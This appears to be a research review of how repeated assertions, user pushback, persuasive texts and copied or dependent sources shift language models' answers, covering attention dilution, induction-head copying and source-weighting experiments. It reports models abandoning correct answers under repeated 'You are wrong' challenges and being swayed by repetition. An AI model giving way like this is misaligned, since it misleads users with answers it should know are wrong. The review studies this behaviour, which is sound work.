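Repeated pushback may change a model's answer even when the user asserts nothing about the subject. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions and followed each one with nine turns of the same remark, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". On mathematics questions, "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 31.5% to 19.1% at its lowest point, and "Think again" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 40.7% to 30.1%. Both are older models.

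He and colleagues also ran a control in which they repeated the question to Gemini nine times without adding a remark. Its accuracy changed by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Neither a longer conversation nor a repeated question had much effect by itself, so the remarks must have caused most of the decline.

A fall in accuracy under pressure doesn't necessarily mean that a model has come to accept some particular falsehood. He and colleagues described the changes with two numbers: p, the chance that a right answer becomes wrong from one turn to the next, and q, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If both stay constant, accuracy eventually settles at

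q / (p + q)

whatever it was at the start. With invented values of 0.15 for p and 0.05 for q, it settles at 25%. A model that began at 40% would get worse and one that began at 10% would get better. Something like this happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where GPT-4.1-nano began at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points under pressure. He and colleagues suggest that it was switching answers more or less at random. An experiment on repeated claims should therefore record how often the model moves to the claim in question, and not only how often it stops being right.

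In Hu and Qu's experiment, six lines that each asserted the same wrong option overturned far more right answers than an instruction to double-check did, even though the lines had no speaker for the model to please.

### Arguments and long texts

Beliefs can also shift when the context fills with new material instead of repeats. Geng and colleagues had models debate each other, with new arguments in every round. In a second version, one model tried to persuade the other using a set technique. Presenting relevant information worked best on GPT-5, which changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 27.2%. Most of the change in stated positions came in the early rounds, but the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on.

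Geng and colleagues also had models read political writings of up to 80,000 words, with nobody trying to persuade them, and asked them 51 survey questions before and after. Grok 4 changed its answer to 27.2% of the questions, Claude 4 Sonnet to 18.4% and GPT-5 to 13.5%. When the models did their own research online, they changed only 1.7% to 10.8% of their answers, perhaps because the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries.

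The models' answers tended to move towards the politics of the text they read, so length alone can't explain the changes. With conservative works, the shift generally grew as the models read more, from 5,000 to 20,000 to 80,000 tokens, while with progressive works it usually came early or not at all. Longer excerpts contain more arguments as well as more words, so comparing excerpts of different lengths doesn't separate the effects of the two.

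Geng and colleagues used a smaller set of texts and questions to test which parts of a text changed a model's answers. In one version they blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question, and in another they showed the model only those sentences. For Grok 4 and conservative works, the full text changed 90% of answers, and so did the text without its 200 most relevant sentences. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from the general framing of a text. But the 50 most relevant sentences alone also changed 90% of Grok 4's answers, and the ten most relevant changed 77%, so a short extract was enough in this case. Blanking out sentences could easily have left other arguments for the same position in place, because the sentences were chosen by similarity of meaning.

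### Which designs isolate repetition

Few of these experiments come close to isolating repetition, which means comparing prompts that differ only in how many copies of a claim they contain.

| Experiment | Prompts compared | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | One table, or the same table twice from one source | Slightly more text |
| Fastowski and Kasneci | A false statement once, or up to ten times | Slightly more text |
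| Hu and Qu | No assertion, or six lines asserting one wrong option | The first assertion |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | A claim never shown, or shown in five feeds | The first exposure and the model's own reactions |
| Griffin and colleagues | A claim not shown before, or shown once | An earlier rating of the claim |
| Huang and colleagues | Before and after up to four messages | Arguments, appeals and pressure |
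| He and colleagues | Before and after up to nine challenges | Pressure, with no claim to repeat |
| Geng and colleagues | Before and after debates or reading | Arguments, information and length |

Schuster and colleagues provide the strongest evidence. They put two competing versions of a fact in the same prompt, so extra length gives neither an obvious advantage. Both copies of the repeated version name the same source, so that version does not have more sources behind it. Fastowski and Kasneci varied the number of copies, which separates the effect of the first copy from that of later ones. However, their control prompt contained only one unrelated sentence, so some of the decline at ten copies could come from the longer prompt. Hu, Luo and colleagues used much longer runs of copies, which can test whether the effect has a limit.

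Schuster and colleagues had the models choose a letter without reasoning first. A model that first writes out what each document contributes might detect that two are the same.

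## What copies of a sentence do inside the network

A second copy of a table influenced the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, although it added no new information. Attention, the operation that passes information from one token to another inside a language model, partly explains this effect.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes the logits for the next token from only the vector at the final position, so anything in the prompt that affects the next token must reach that vector.

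Each layer has several attention heads, which work side by side. A head computes two shorter vectors for every token, a key and a value, and a third, the query, for the current token. Comparing the query with the key of token t gives a score s_t, and the head's output is

output = Σ exp(s_t) v_t / Σ exp(s_t)

where v_t is the value of token t and both sums run over the current token and all earlier ones. This is a weighted average. The weights sum to 1, so one part of the prompt can gain weight only if the rest loses it. Researchers call this attention dilution.

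As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a prompt consists of a question and N copies of a false sentence, and the question has ten times the attention weight of one copy. The copies then receive N/(N + 10) of the attention. Suppose the question alone gives a logit gap of −3, where a negative gap means that the right answer is ahead. The table shows the gap for a false sentence that would give +1 if it received all the attention, and for one that would give −1. A false sentence can have a negative value because some of its words may favour the right answer, as "the capital of Germany" does in "The capital of Germany is Munich." The last column treats each copy as an independent report from a source that is right 65% of the time, so each copy adds 0.619 to the gap.

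| Copies | Copies' share of attention | Gap, sentence worth +1 | Gap, sentence worth −1 | Gap if each copy were an independent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | 9% | −2.64 | −2.82 | −2.38 |
| 10 | 50% | −1.00 | −2.00 | +3.19 |
| 100 | 91% | +0.64 | −1.18 | +58.9 |
| 1,000 | 99% | +0.96 | −1.02 | +616 |
| No limit | 100% | +1 | −1 | no limit |

As copies are added, the average can approach their value but never pass it. The sentence with a value of +1 brings the gap to zero at 30 copies and flips the answer after that, while the sentence with a value of −1 never flips it. A real model has hundreds of heads with different weights, and later layers change their output, so its logit gap may not follow either curve.

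### Why the output settles

Hu and colleagues proved that a whole transformer also settles down, under certain assumptions. Their prompts have a fixed question and a fixed ending, with copies in between. Under these assumptions, the vector at the last token approaches a limit as the number of copies grows.

The proof assumes a model with no randomness and an infinite context window, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It also assumes that the model's internal vectors stay within some fixed size however long the prompt gets, and that the model handles word order only through rotary position embedding. This common method rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so position affects the attention score between two tokens only through the distance between them.

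The argument goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. In the first layer, all copies have the same keys and values and differ only in their distance from the last token. As that distance changes, the score rises and falls as a sum of finitely many waves, so it stays within fixed limits.
2. Averaged over more and more copies, such a pattern settles at a fixed value. The question and the ending have a fixed number of tokens, so their share of the attention shrinks towards zero. The output of each head therefore approaches a limit.
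3. The rest of the layer turns small changes in its input into small changes in its output, so the last token's vector also approaches a limit.
4. The second layer no longer receives identical copies, because each copy's vectors now reflect what came before it. But late copies all follow a long run of other copies, which makes their vectors nearly identical. The early copies that still differ are limited in number, and their share of the attention shrinks to zero as well.
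5. The same argument therefore works for the second layer, and then for every layer after it.

Once the last vector settles, so do the logits. The gap between the repeated answer a and the model's original answer b is

logit gap = (w_a − w_b) · E

where E is the last vector and w_a and w_b are the output weights for the two answers. If the limit of this gap is positive, enough copies will flip the answer. If it is negative, the original answer stays ahead once the number of copies is large enough.

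Hu and colleagues' proof implies that, with endless copies, the last vector depends only on the repeated sentence and on how the prompt ends, because the question's share of the attention goes to zero in every layer. Two different questions followed by endless copies of '"Five" is true.' would get the same answer probabilities. Hu and colleagues describe these limits as dependent on the question, but the question matters only indirectly, by determining which sentence the researchers repeat and which two answers they compare.

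Earlier work on repeated tokens reached similar conclusions. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that in a one-layer transformer, when some ordinary words are followed by more and more copies of a single token, the last vector approaches the one that token would have on its own. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that different prompts can produce almost the same last vector, such as increasingly long runs of the digit 1 followed by a 0.

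These results describe very long prompts, and a thousand copies may still be far from the limit. Attention weights grow exponentially with scores, so a question token that scores 10 points higher than a copy gets about 22,000 times the copy's weight. If a head has only one such question token, a thousand copies together would get about 4% of the attention. An answer that hasn't changed after 1,000 copies could therefore still change with more.

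A network may keep track of how often something appears even when its output is wrong. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) studied why models miscount the occurrences of a word in a list. In five small Llama and Qwen models, a simple linear readout recovered the correct count almost perfectly from the vectors after every layer. The models still answered wrongly because a feed-forward block about 85% to 93% of the way through the network overwrote the count. Switching that block off changed the wrong answer. If the same holds for repeated claims, which Venkatesh did not test, a model could contain the information needed to discount copies and still fail to use it.

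### Tests with up to 1,000 copies

Hu and colleagues tested their theory on six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 2,330 questions from three datasets. They checked whether each layer's contribution to the logit gap had settled by 1,000 copies. When they allowed a remaining variation of 0.1 relative to the total shift, 87% to 100% of layers had settled, depending on the model and dataset. With a stricter tolerance of 0.01, the range was 34% to 95%. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest figure at both tolerances. The probabilities for the next token also levelled off.

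They then estimated the limiting logit gap for each prompt and used its sign to predict whether the copies would change the model's answer. The table gives the average accuracy of these predictions over the six models.

| Possible change | 500 copies | 750 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer to another | 85.5% | 85.7% | 86.1% |
| Right answer to wrong | 82.6% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
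| Wrong answer to right | 80.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |

These figures measure how good an approximation is. They don't show that a short prompt can predict what a long one will do. To predict the answer after 1,000 copies, Hu and colleagues ran the model on the prompt with all 1,000 copies, a run that also gives the real logit gap. They used the vectors from that run in their calculation, approximating the attention to the copies by sampling some of them and counting the other tokens exactly.

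Always predicting that the answer would change would also have done well. Hu and colleagues report both accuracy and F1, which ignores correct predictions that an event won't happen, so the share of those predictions can be worked out from the two scores. If F1 treats a changed answer as the event, correct predictions of "no change" made up at most about 6% of cases at 1,000 copies in five of the six models. In those models, always predicting a change would have been at most about 6 points less accurate than the predictions they report, and could have been more accurate. This would also mean that most of the answers they scored in those models changed, although Hu and colleagues stress the ones that didn't.

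For the sixth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the accuracy of the predictions for changes from wrong to right jumped from 63.7% at 750 copies to 98.8% at 1,000. This jump accounts for the rise in the average, and it is hard to reconcile with the model having nearly settled.

### A shift that levels off can still be double-counting

Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions "do not act as accumulating evidence during inference". They are right that models don't keep adding the same weight for each copy, but the answer can still shift much too far before it levels off.

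The theorem assumes that the network's internal vectors stay within a fixed size, which already puts an upper limit on the logit gap. This assumption is reasonable because transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors. The theorem then proves that the gap approaches a single value as copies accumulate, instead of swinging back and forth forever.

The effect of real evidence can level off too, as it does when more and more analysts work from the same accounts. A model that treated copies as overlapping reports would also produce a levelling curve, so such a curve can't show that a model gives copies no weight as evidence. A better test is whether copies after the first change the log-odds. Later copies did matter in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where some answers flipped only after many copies.

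A limited shift can also be enough to flip an answer. In the toy case, the gap moves from −3 to +1, which raises the false answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.73 if only two answers are possible. Justifying that increase would take six or seven independent reports, but the copies together should count as one at most.

The theorem covers only one block of text repeated word for word. It doesn't apply to paraphrases, new arguments or distinct examples, so it is a weak basis for a safety guarantee. Real context windows are also finite, and the proof doesn't establish how many copies a model needs to get close to its limit.

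### Copying without belief

Averaging explains why the effect of copies levels off, but not why repeating an answer makes it more likely. Much of that may come from copying. Gumaan, whose work on failed commands appears below, cites induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came next there. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the one before it, which lets the induction head find tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

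If a prompt contains "The capital of Germany is Munich." and ends with "The capital of Germany is", an induction head finds the earlier "is" and raises the logit of "Munich". It would do the same with a made-up word, because the operation doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

Hu and colleagues' prompts could trigger this mechanism. As printed in their appendix, the prompts for open-ended questions end with an opening quotation mark after "Answer:", and in every copy of '"Five" is true.' the word "Five" directly follows an opening quotation mark. An induction head would make "Five" more likely whatever the question was. The multiple-choice prompts end with "Answer:", which doesn't occur in the copies, so they have no such match. Comparing open-ended prompts with and without the final quotation mark would show how much this matters.

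Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already explained part of in-context learning this way in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*. They describe a token reinforcement loop, in which any two tokens that appear together several times in the prompt become strongly linked. They argue that this inevitably results from training a model to predict text. The loop helps a model follow the format of well-chosen examples, but it also creates false links when two tokens appear together by chance.

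A model's own output can start such a loop. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the opening words of 16,000 human-written sentences and always took the most probable next token. A repeating sequence appeared in 82% of the continuations. The probability of the repeated tokens rose from one cycle to the next and then levelled off.

They also prompted the models with two copies of the same sequences, which produced the same loops. In Pythia-1.4B, two of the attention heads they singled out favoured continuing the loop in both settings. Others did so in only one, and with the two-copy prompts some heads increasingly favoured breaking the loop. The same repetitive text can therefore come from different mechanisms, and parts of the network may counteract it.

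Copying and evidence usually favor the same output, since a prompt that repeats a claim also asserts it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) separated the two by studying software agents, which are language models that issue commands to other programs. When a command fails, the software normally adds the failed command and an error message to the prompt and asks the model to continue. The error message is evidence against using that command again, but the prompt now contains the command's text, which the model could copy.

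Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. A record of a failed command raised the log-probability of writing exactly the same command again by an average of 17.38 nats, the natural-log units this report uses for log-odds. Spread over all the tokens in the command, that is about 1.03 nats per token, which makes each token about 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidate commands, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

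He then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't say whether the command had worked. This version still produced 83% of the increase, so most of the effect came from having the command in the prompt. Other changes to the record also support this. Each figure in the table is a difference from the standard record of one failure. The last row averages all six models, and the other rows average two of them.

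| Change to the record | Change in log-probability of repeating the command (nats) |
|---|---|
| The same command fails twice | +3.33 |
| The same command fails three times | +4.03 |
| The error message also quotes the command | +0.71 |
| The error message adds a hint about the correct form | −0.20 (not significant) |
| An instruction says not to repeat failed commands | +0.07 (not significant) |
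| A description of the failure replaces the command | −13.22 |

Removing the exact text had by far the largest effect, even though the description still included what had gone wrong. In another test on two models, a note saying only that an attempt had failed worked slightly better than the description, so the description's wording can't explain the result. The effect of repeated failures also leveled off quickly. The second failure added 3.33 nats and the third only 0.70, even though each was further evidence against the command.

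Gumaan also let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks by itself. With the standard record, 31% of its failed commands repeated an earlier failure exactly. Blocking the model from writing those strings again cut this to 8% but didn't help it complete more tasks. Deleting the failed attempt from the prompt raised the repetition rate to 80%, because the model then faced the same prompt as before and always chose the most probable continuation.

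Within each model family, the larger model showed a smaller copying effect. Gumaan fitted a line to the results from the six models, which predicts that the effect reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moved this point to between 20 and 79 billion, so he rejects the extrapolation. His experiments don't show whether large current models behave the same way.

### Repeating a whole prompt

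Repetition can also make a model more accurate. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven commercial models each prompt either once or twice in a row and told them to answer without reasoning first. Across 70 combinations of model and test, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone should produce about as many losses as wins, so it is unlikely to explain this result.

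A second copy of a prompt can help a transformer, even though it adds no new information, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In one test, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The model processes the names before the question, so their vectors can't reflect what the question asks for. In the second copy, the names come after the first copy of the question, so their vectors can reflect it. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this test from 21% to 97%.

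Other results fit this explanation. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version didn't help, so the extra length was not the cause. In multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than after it. When models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which gives them a second copy anyway.

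Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no reliable benefit from repeating only the question. They tested five models on three sets of reading questions, with each question appearing one, three or five times in the prompt. Accuracy rose by up to 6 points in some cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With 500 questions from each set, the test could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

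Some of this fits the explanation from one-directional attention. In the main version, the passage came first, so the model could attend to all of it while processing even the first copy of the question, and further copies added little. But Shaier and colleagues also put the question both before and after the passage. The model could then attend to the question while processing the passage, as it can in the second copy of a repeated prompt, yet accuracy still did not improve. Perhaps accuracy had little room to improve on these tasks. On one dataset, the models already answered 90% to 99% of the questions correctly when they had the passage, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite usually failed to find the 25th name when the prompt appeared only once.

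Repeating a whole prompt also affects attention weights differently from repeating one claim. In the toy case, ten copies of the false sentence together have the same weight as the question. Doubling the entire prompt doubles both weights and leaves the copies' share at 50%, while doubling only the copies raises it to 67%. An experiment could use this difference by repeating either all of a set of conflicting documents or only one of them. If only the second shifted a model's preference, the cause would be the imbalance rather than the extra processing.

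## Whether models tell copies from independent sources

In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, both copies of the repeated table could name the same user, which gave the models enough information to identify the second copy as redundant. The models may have failed to connect the two, or they may have connected them and still given the second one weight. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by stating in the prompt exactly how the reports are related. Any remaining error must then come from how the model weighs the reports.

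### When the prompt states how the reports are related

Shao and colleagues did this with invented sources of the kind described earlier. A source may be wrong about a claim, and its reports may misstate its view. Each case has two sources with three reports each.

They chose the two error rates so that each report is right 65% of the time and the correctness of reports from the same source has a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At a correlation of 0.3, each report misstates its source's view 19.9% of the time. At 1, reports never misstate the view, so the second and third reports add no information. At 0, the source's view is always right and each report misstates it independently of the others, so the reports are independent even though they carry the same source label.

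The prompt included all of these numbers, along with the claim's starting probability and the source of each report, so a program could compute the correct probability for each of the 2,976 cases. There were 744 cases at each level of correlation.

To measure how much a model relied on a source whose three reports agreed, Shao and colleagues fitted a line to the model's answers on the log-odds scale. A weight of 1 means the source moved the answer as far as one independent report should. The correct weight is 3 when the correlation between reports is 0, and 1 when the correlation is 1. The table shows the two correlation levels in between.

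| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.700 | 1.274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.702 | 1.275 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.640 | 2.177 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.672 | 0.782 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave 5,952 answers across all four levels, and all but 3 were within 0.001 of the correct probability.

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing sources too much weight at every level of correlation, with 3.908 instead of 3 at a correlation of 0 and 2.914 instead of 1 at a correlation of 1. The excess at 0 is a general overreaction to evidence of about 30%, since independent reports can't be double-counted. The same overreaction at a correlation of 1 would have produced a weight of only about 1.3. The actual weight of 2.914 is close to the 3 a reader would get by treating three copies as independent reports.

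GPT-6 Luna gave back the starting probability in more than half of its answers, so its low weights don't reflect careful discounting. The fitted line describes Haiku's and Luna's answers less well than those of the other two models, so the weights for Haiku and Luna are rough summaries.

Reasoning may explain much of the difference between the models. Opus and Sol ran with reasoning on, at low effort, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off. In a later run on 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues told the models not to show their working. Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its answers within 0.001 of the correct probability fell from 375 to 75. The runs took place at different times, so the instruction may not be the only cause of these drops.

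Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, also gave copies far too much weight. At full dependence, their weights were 3.4 and 5.5.

The accurate models could also tell a copy from a new report when the prompt labelled each one. Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a new report from the same source, an exact copy or a paraphrase. Opus and Sol changed their answers by the correct amount for the new report and gave almost identical answers for the copy and the paraphrase.

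Their accuracy depended on having the numbers, though. In an exploratory test, Shao and colleagues withheld the error rates and the correlation, and described the dependence with one of four phrases. Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 when given the numbers. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because a phrase doesn't specify a correlation. When the phrase described stronger dependence, both models still gave less weight to a source whose reports agreed, relative to one whose reports split. The main experiment therefore shows that these two models can do the calculation, but not that they can find out how reports are related.

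### What "count each source once" costs

Developers often try to prevent double-counting by telling a model to count each source once. In one test of this approach, Shao and colleagues told a model to use only each source's earliest report and to treat that report as right 65% of the time.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5 and all six reports support it. If the reports are fully dependent, they provide only as much evidence as two independent reports, so the probability should rise to 0.775, which is what the instruction gives. If the reports are independent, the probability should rise to 0.976, but the instruction still gives 0.775 because it discards four good reports.

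The table shows the average error at each level of correlation, where error is the squared difference between the answer and the correct probability. The last three columns come from programs that apply a fixed rule.

| Correlation | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, told to count once | Earliest report of each source | All six reports counted fully | Majority of each source's reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
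| 0 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | 0.0447 | 0 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 | 0.0235 | 0.0092 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 | 0.0117 | 0.0209 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0296 | 0 |

Haiku followed the instruction closely, so it made the same errors as the rule. This made its answers worse when the reports were independent or weakly dependent and better when they were strongly dependent. At full dependence, its error fell by 0.030.

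Opus and Sol had almost no error to begin with, so the instruction had little room to help them. They followed it exactly in every case, and when the reports were independent (a correlation of 0), it raised their error by 0.044, equivalent to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna's error fell by 0.014 at the same correlation, although Luna gave the answer the instruction called for in only one of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the starting probability. Checking whether a model follows such an instruction is therefore a poor way to tell whether its answers improve.

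Taking the majority of each source's reports is a better rule than taking the earliest, and both rules count each source only once. When a source's reports split two to one, together they give as much evidence as a single report on the majority side, at any correlation below 1. The earliest report is on the minority side in a third of those cases. Shao and colleagues calculated the majority rule's errors but didn't test it as an instruction to a model.

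They tested a milder note, which told the model that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both over- and under-counting. The note never raised the four commercial models' average error by more than 0.0002 at any level. But Haiku needed help, and the note lowered its error at full dependence by only 0.003. Listing the reports under a heading for each source lowered the four models' average error by only 0.001 to 0.002.

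Outside such experiments, nobody knows the correct probability. Shao and colleagues point out that a developer can still test an instruction on questions with known answers. The developer asks each question with and without the instruction, then compares the average squared distance between the model's probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). The difference between the two averages estimates the same improvement, but this method takes more questions because the outcomes vary.

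### When the model must work out the relation itself

Ordinary documents rarely state how much of their error they share. Metales and colleagues tested how models respond to news reports with weaker clues to this, such as outlet names, wording, or a note about where the stories came from. They used 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior information about them, and without a report the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted when it had to answer True or False. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the table mainly shows how much weight they gave to the reports.

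| What the model read | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Three outlets, each with its own wording | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three copies from three outlets, and a note that they are one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
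| Three copies from three outlets, and a table of their origins | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Three wordings, and a note that they are rewrites of one story | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets but not the number of copies. Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, responded to both. Both patterns are poor tests of independence, because three outlets that print identical text have probably taken it from one place. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so more copies could have almost no effect.

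Gemini 2.5 Pro gave three copies only slightly more weight than one report, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the three reports used different wording, it accepted every claim. Wording is easy to manipulate, as Bara's experiment with stock explanations showed, and a language model can reword one story in any number of ways.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the most sensitive to stated origins. If it had counted three copies as one report, the note should have lowered its acceptance to about 64%, but acceptance fell to zero and it answered False for 90% of the claims. Having to choose between True and False may explain most of this. When it could also answer Unsure, it did so for all the claims after copies with the note, much as it had for most claims after one report. The Unsure option also made phi4's double-counting easier to see. Phi4 accepted 33% of claims after one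 report and 96% after three copies, so forced answers can't explain the increase.

Acceptance rose at first with more copies, but with ten copies it fell to 0.44 for Llama 3.2 and 0.50 for phi4. Some of phi4's answers to the longer prompts ran past the length limit and counted as not accepted, which may account for part of its drop.

Stating the source can also make a model give too little weight to reports that are not copies. According to Shao and colleagues, statements about sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. This error is small compared with the 0.619 that a report with 65% reliability should add, but it is in the direction that a count-once rule would predict. In *Copies or Sources?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine messages from several other models. They varied whether the messages were copies, summaries or separate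 evidence, and compared the answers with the exact result for independent sensors.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measures the effect of independence in a larger set of disputes. Its 500 scenarios distinguish observers, who recorded something about an event, from messengers, who pass on a record without adding to it, so two speakers who agree may have separate records or share one. The prompts also vary how often each observer had been right before and how well the current evidence identifies its subject. Each model chooses between two answers, and the researchers change one factor at a time and count how many choices change.

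In separate prompts, they asked the models which observer had the better track record. The table gives results for six of the 13 models. The last two columns show changes in choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Swapping the two records | Independent rather than shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
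| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify which observer had the better record. GPT-6 Sol always chose that observer's answer, while Qwen3.8-27B made the same choices whichever observer had the better record. Both models barely reacted to whether the evidence was independent, but the reasons may differ. If past accuracy decides every choice GPT-6 Sol makes, independence can't change the choice even if it changes the model's confidence. The later GPT-6.1 Sol handled dependence almost perfectly when Shao and colleagues asked for a probability and supplied the numbers. A choice between two answers is a coarse measure of how much weight a model gives to independence, so a measured effect near zero doesn't prove that the model ignores shared origins.

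### Recognising shared origin without using it

Zhang and colleagues' recognition scores concern past accuracy. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues used medical papers to test more directly whether a model that can identify reports with a common origin also treats them as dependent.

One of their claims is that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The two other papers are a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE. In the recognition task, the model sees both papers and picks the one from an independent study. In the aggregation task, which uses a fresh prompt, it sees the existing evidence plus one of the two papers and gives a combined judgement, including whether the added paper independently corroborates the claim.

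GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all 10 attempts, but in the aggregation task it marked the second STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all 5 attempts. The same happened with two other claims, one about an asthma drug and one about drugs for kidney disease. Krishna and colleagues saw the same contrast in some of their tests of Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B picked the right paper in only 5 of 10 attempts. A model that always chose the first paper would get the same score, because the order was reversed in half of the attempts.

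The comparison rests on only three claims, since repeated attempts with the same prompt only show that the answer is stable. The two tasks also differ in presentation as well as purpose. One shows both papers side by side, which draws attention to their origins, while the aggregation task shows only one paper. GPT-5.5 may have skipped checking the origin when nothing prompted it to, rather than checked it and disregarded the result. The error also concerns how the model labels the second paper, and a model that mislabels it can still reach the right verdict on the drug.

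Similarly, models can adopt an answer even when they are able to recognize that it is wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials in which a tool, document or user proposed an answer to a question. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them separately.

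Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of a proposal with an equation for two answers, the proposed one v and an alternative y:

ln( p(v) / p(y) ) = k × ln( q(v) / q(y) ) + tilt

Here q is the model's probability for an answer before the proposal and p is its probability afterwards. The tilt is the amount the proposal adds to the log-odds, and k is the fraction of the model's earlier log-odds that remains. Bayes' rule requires k to be 1. On arithmetic questions, k was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured. If k is 0.4, a model's initial log-odds of −2.2 for a proposed answer shrink to −0.88 before the tilt is added.

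The equation also makes clear how much to trust a source that shares the reader's mistakes. For a Bayesian reader, the push is

ln( r / (1 − r) ) − ln( P(the source proposes v when it is wrong) )

where r is the probability that the source is right. Suppose r is 0.9. If the source's wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 possibilities, the push is 2.20 + 4.61 = 6.81. If half of its wrong answers are the same common mistake, a proposal of that answer deserves a push of only 2.20 + 0.69 = 2.89 (the numbers are invented). A second model trained on similar data may well make the same common mistakes as the first, so agreement between them can be weak evidence even when neither has read the other's answer.

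In the experiments, models adopted their own typical errors more readily than unfamiliar ones. This is reasonable in itself, since an answer that already seemed likely should be more credible, but it makes shared errors more dangerous. Proposals containing a model's own typical errors reduced its accuracy more steeply than proposals containing random errors at the same rate. Kawada and Kellis also found that successive pieces of evidence moved the models by less than the sum of their separate effects. That is appropriate only when the evidence overlaps, so this finding alone doesn't show that a model can tell overlapping evidence from independent evidence.

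### The weight of a belief

Copies can also affect a model without changing its current answer. If a source reports that a coin lands heads 75% of the time, repeating the report should leave the estimate at 75%. A model that counts each copy as a separate source may also answer 75%, but it will give too little weight to new tosses. To detect this, an experimenter has to supply new evidence and measure how far the answer moves.

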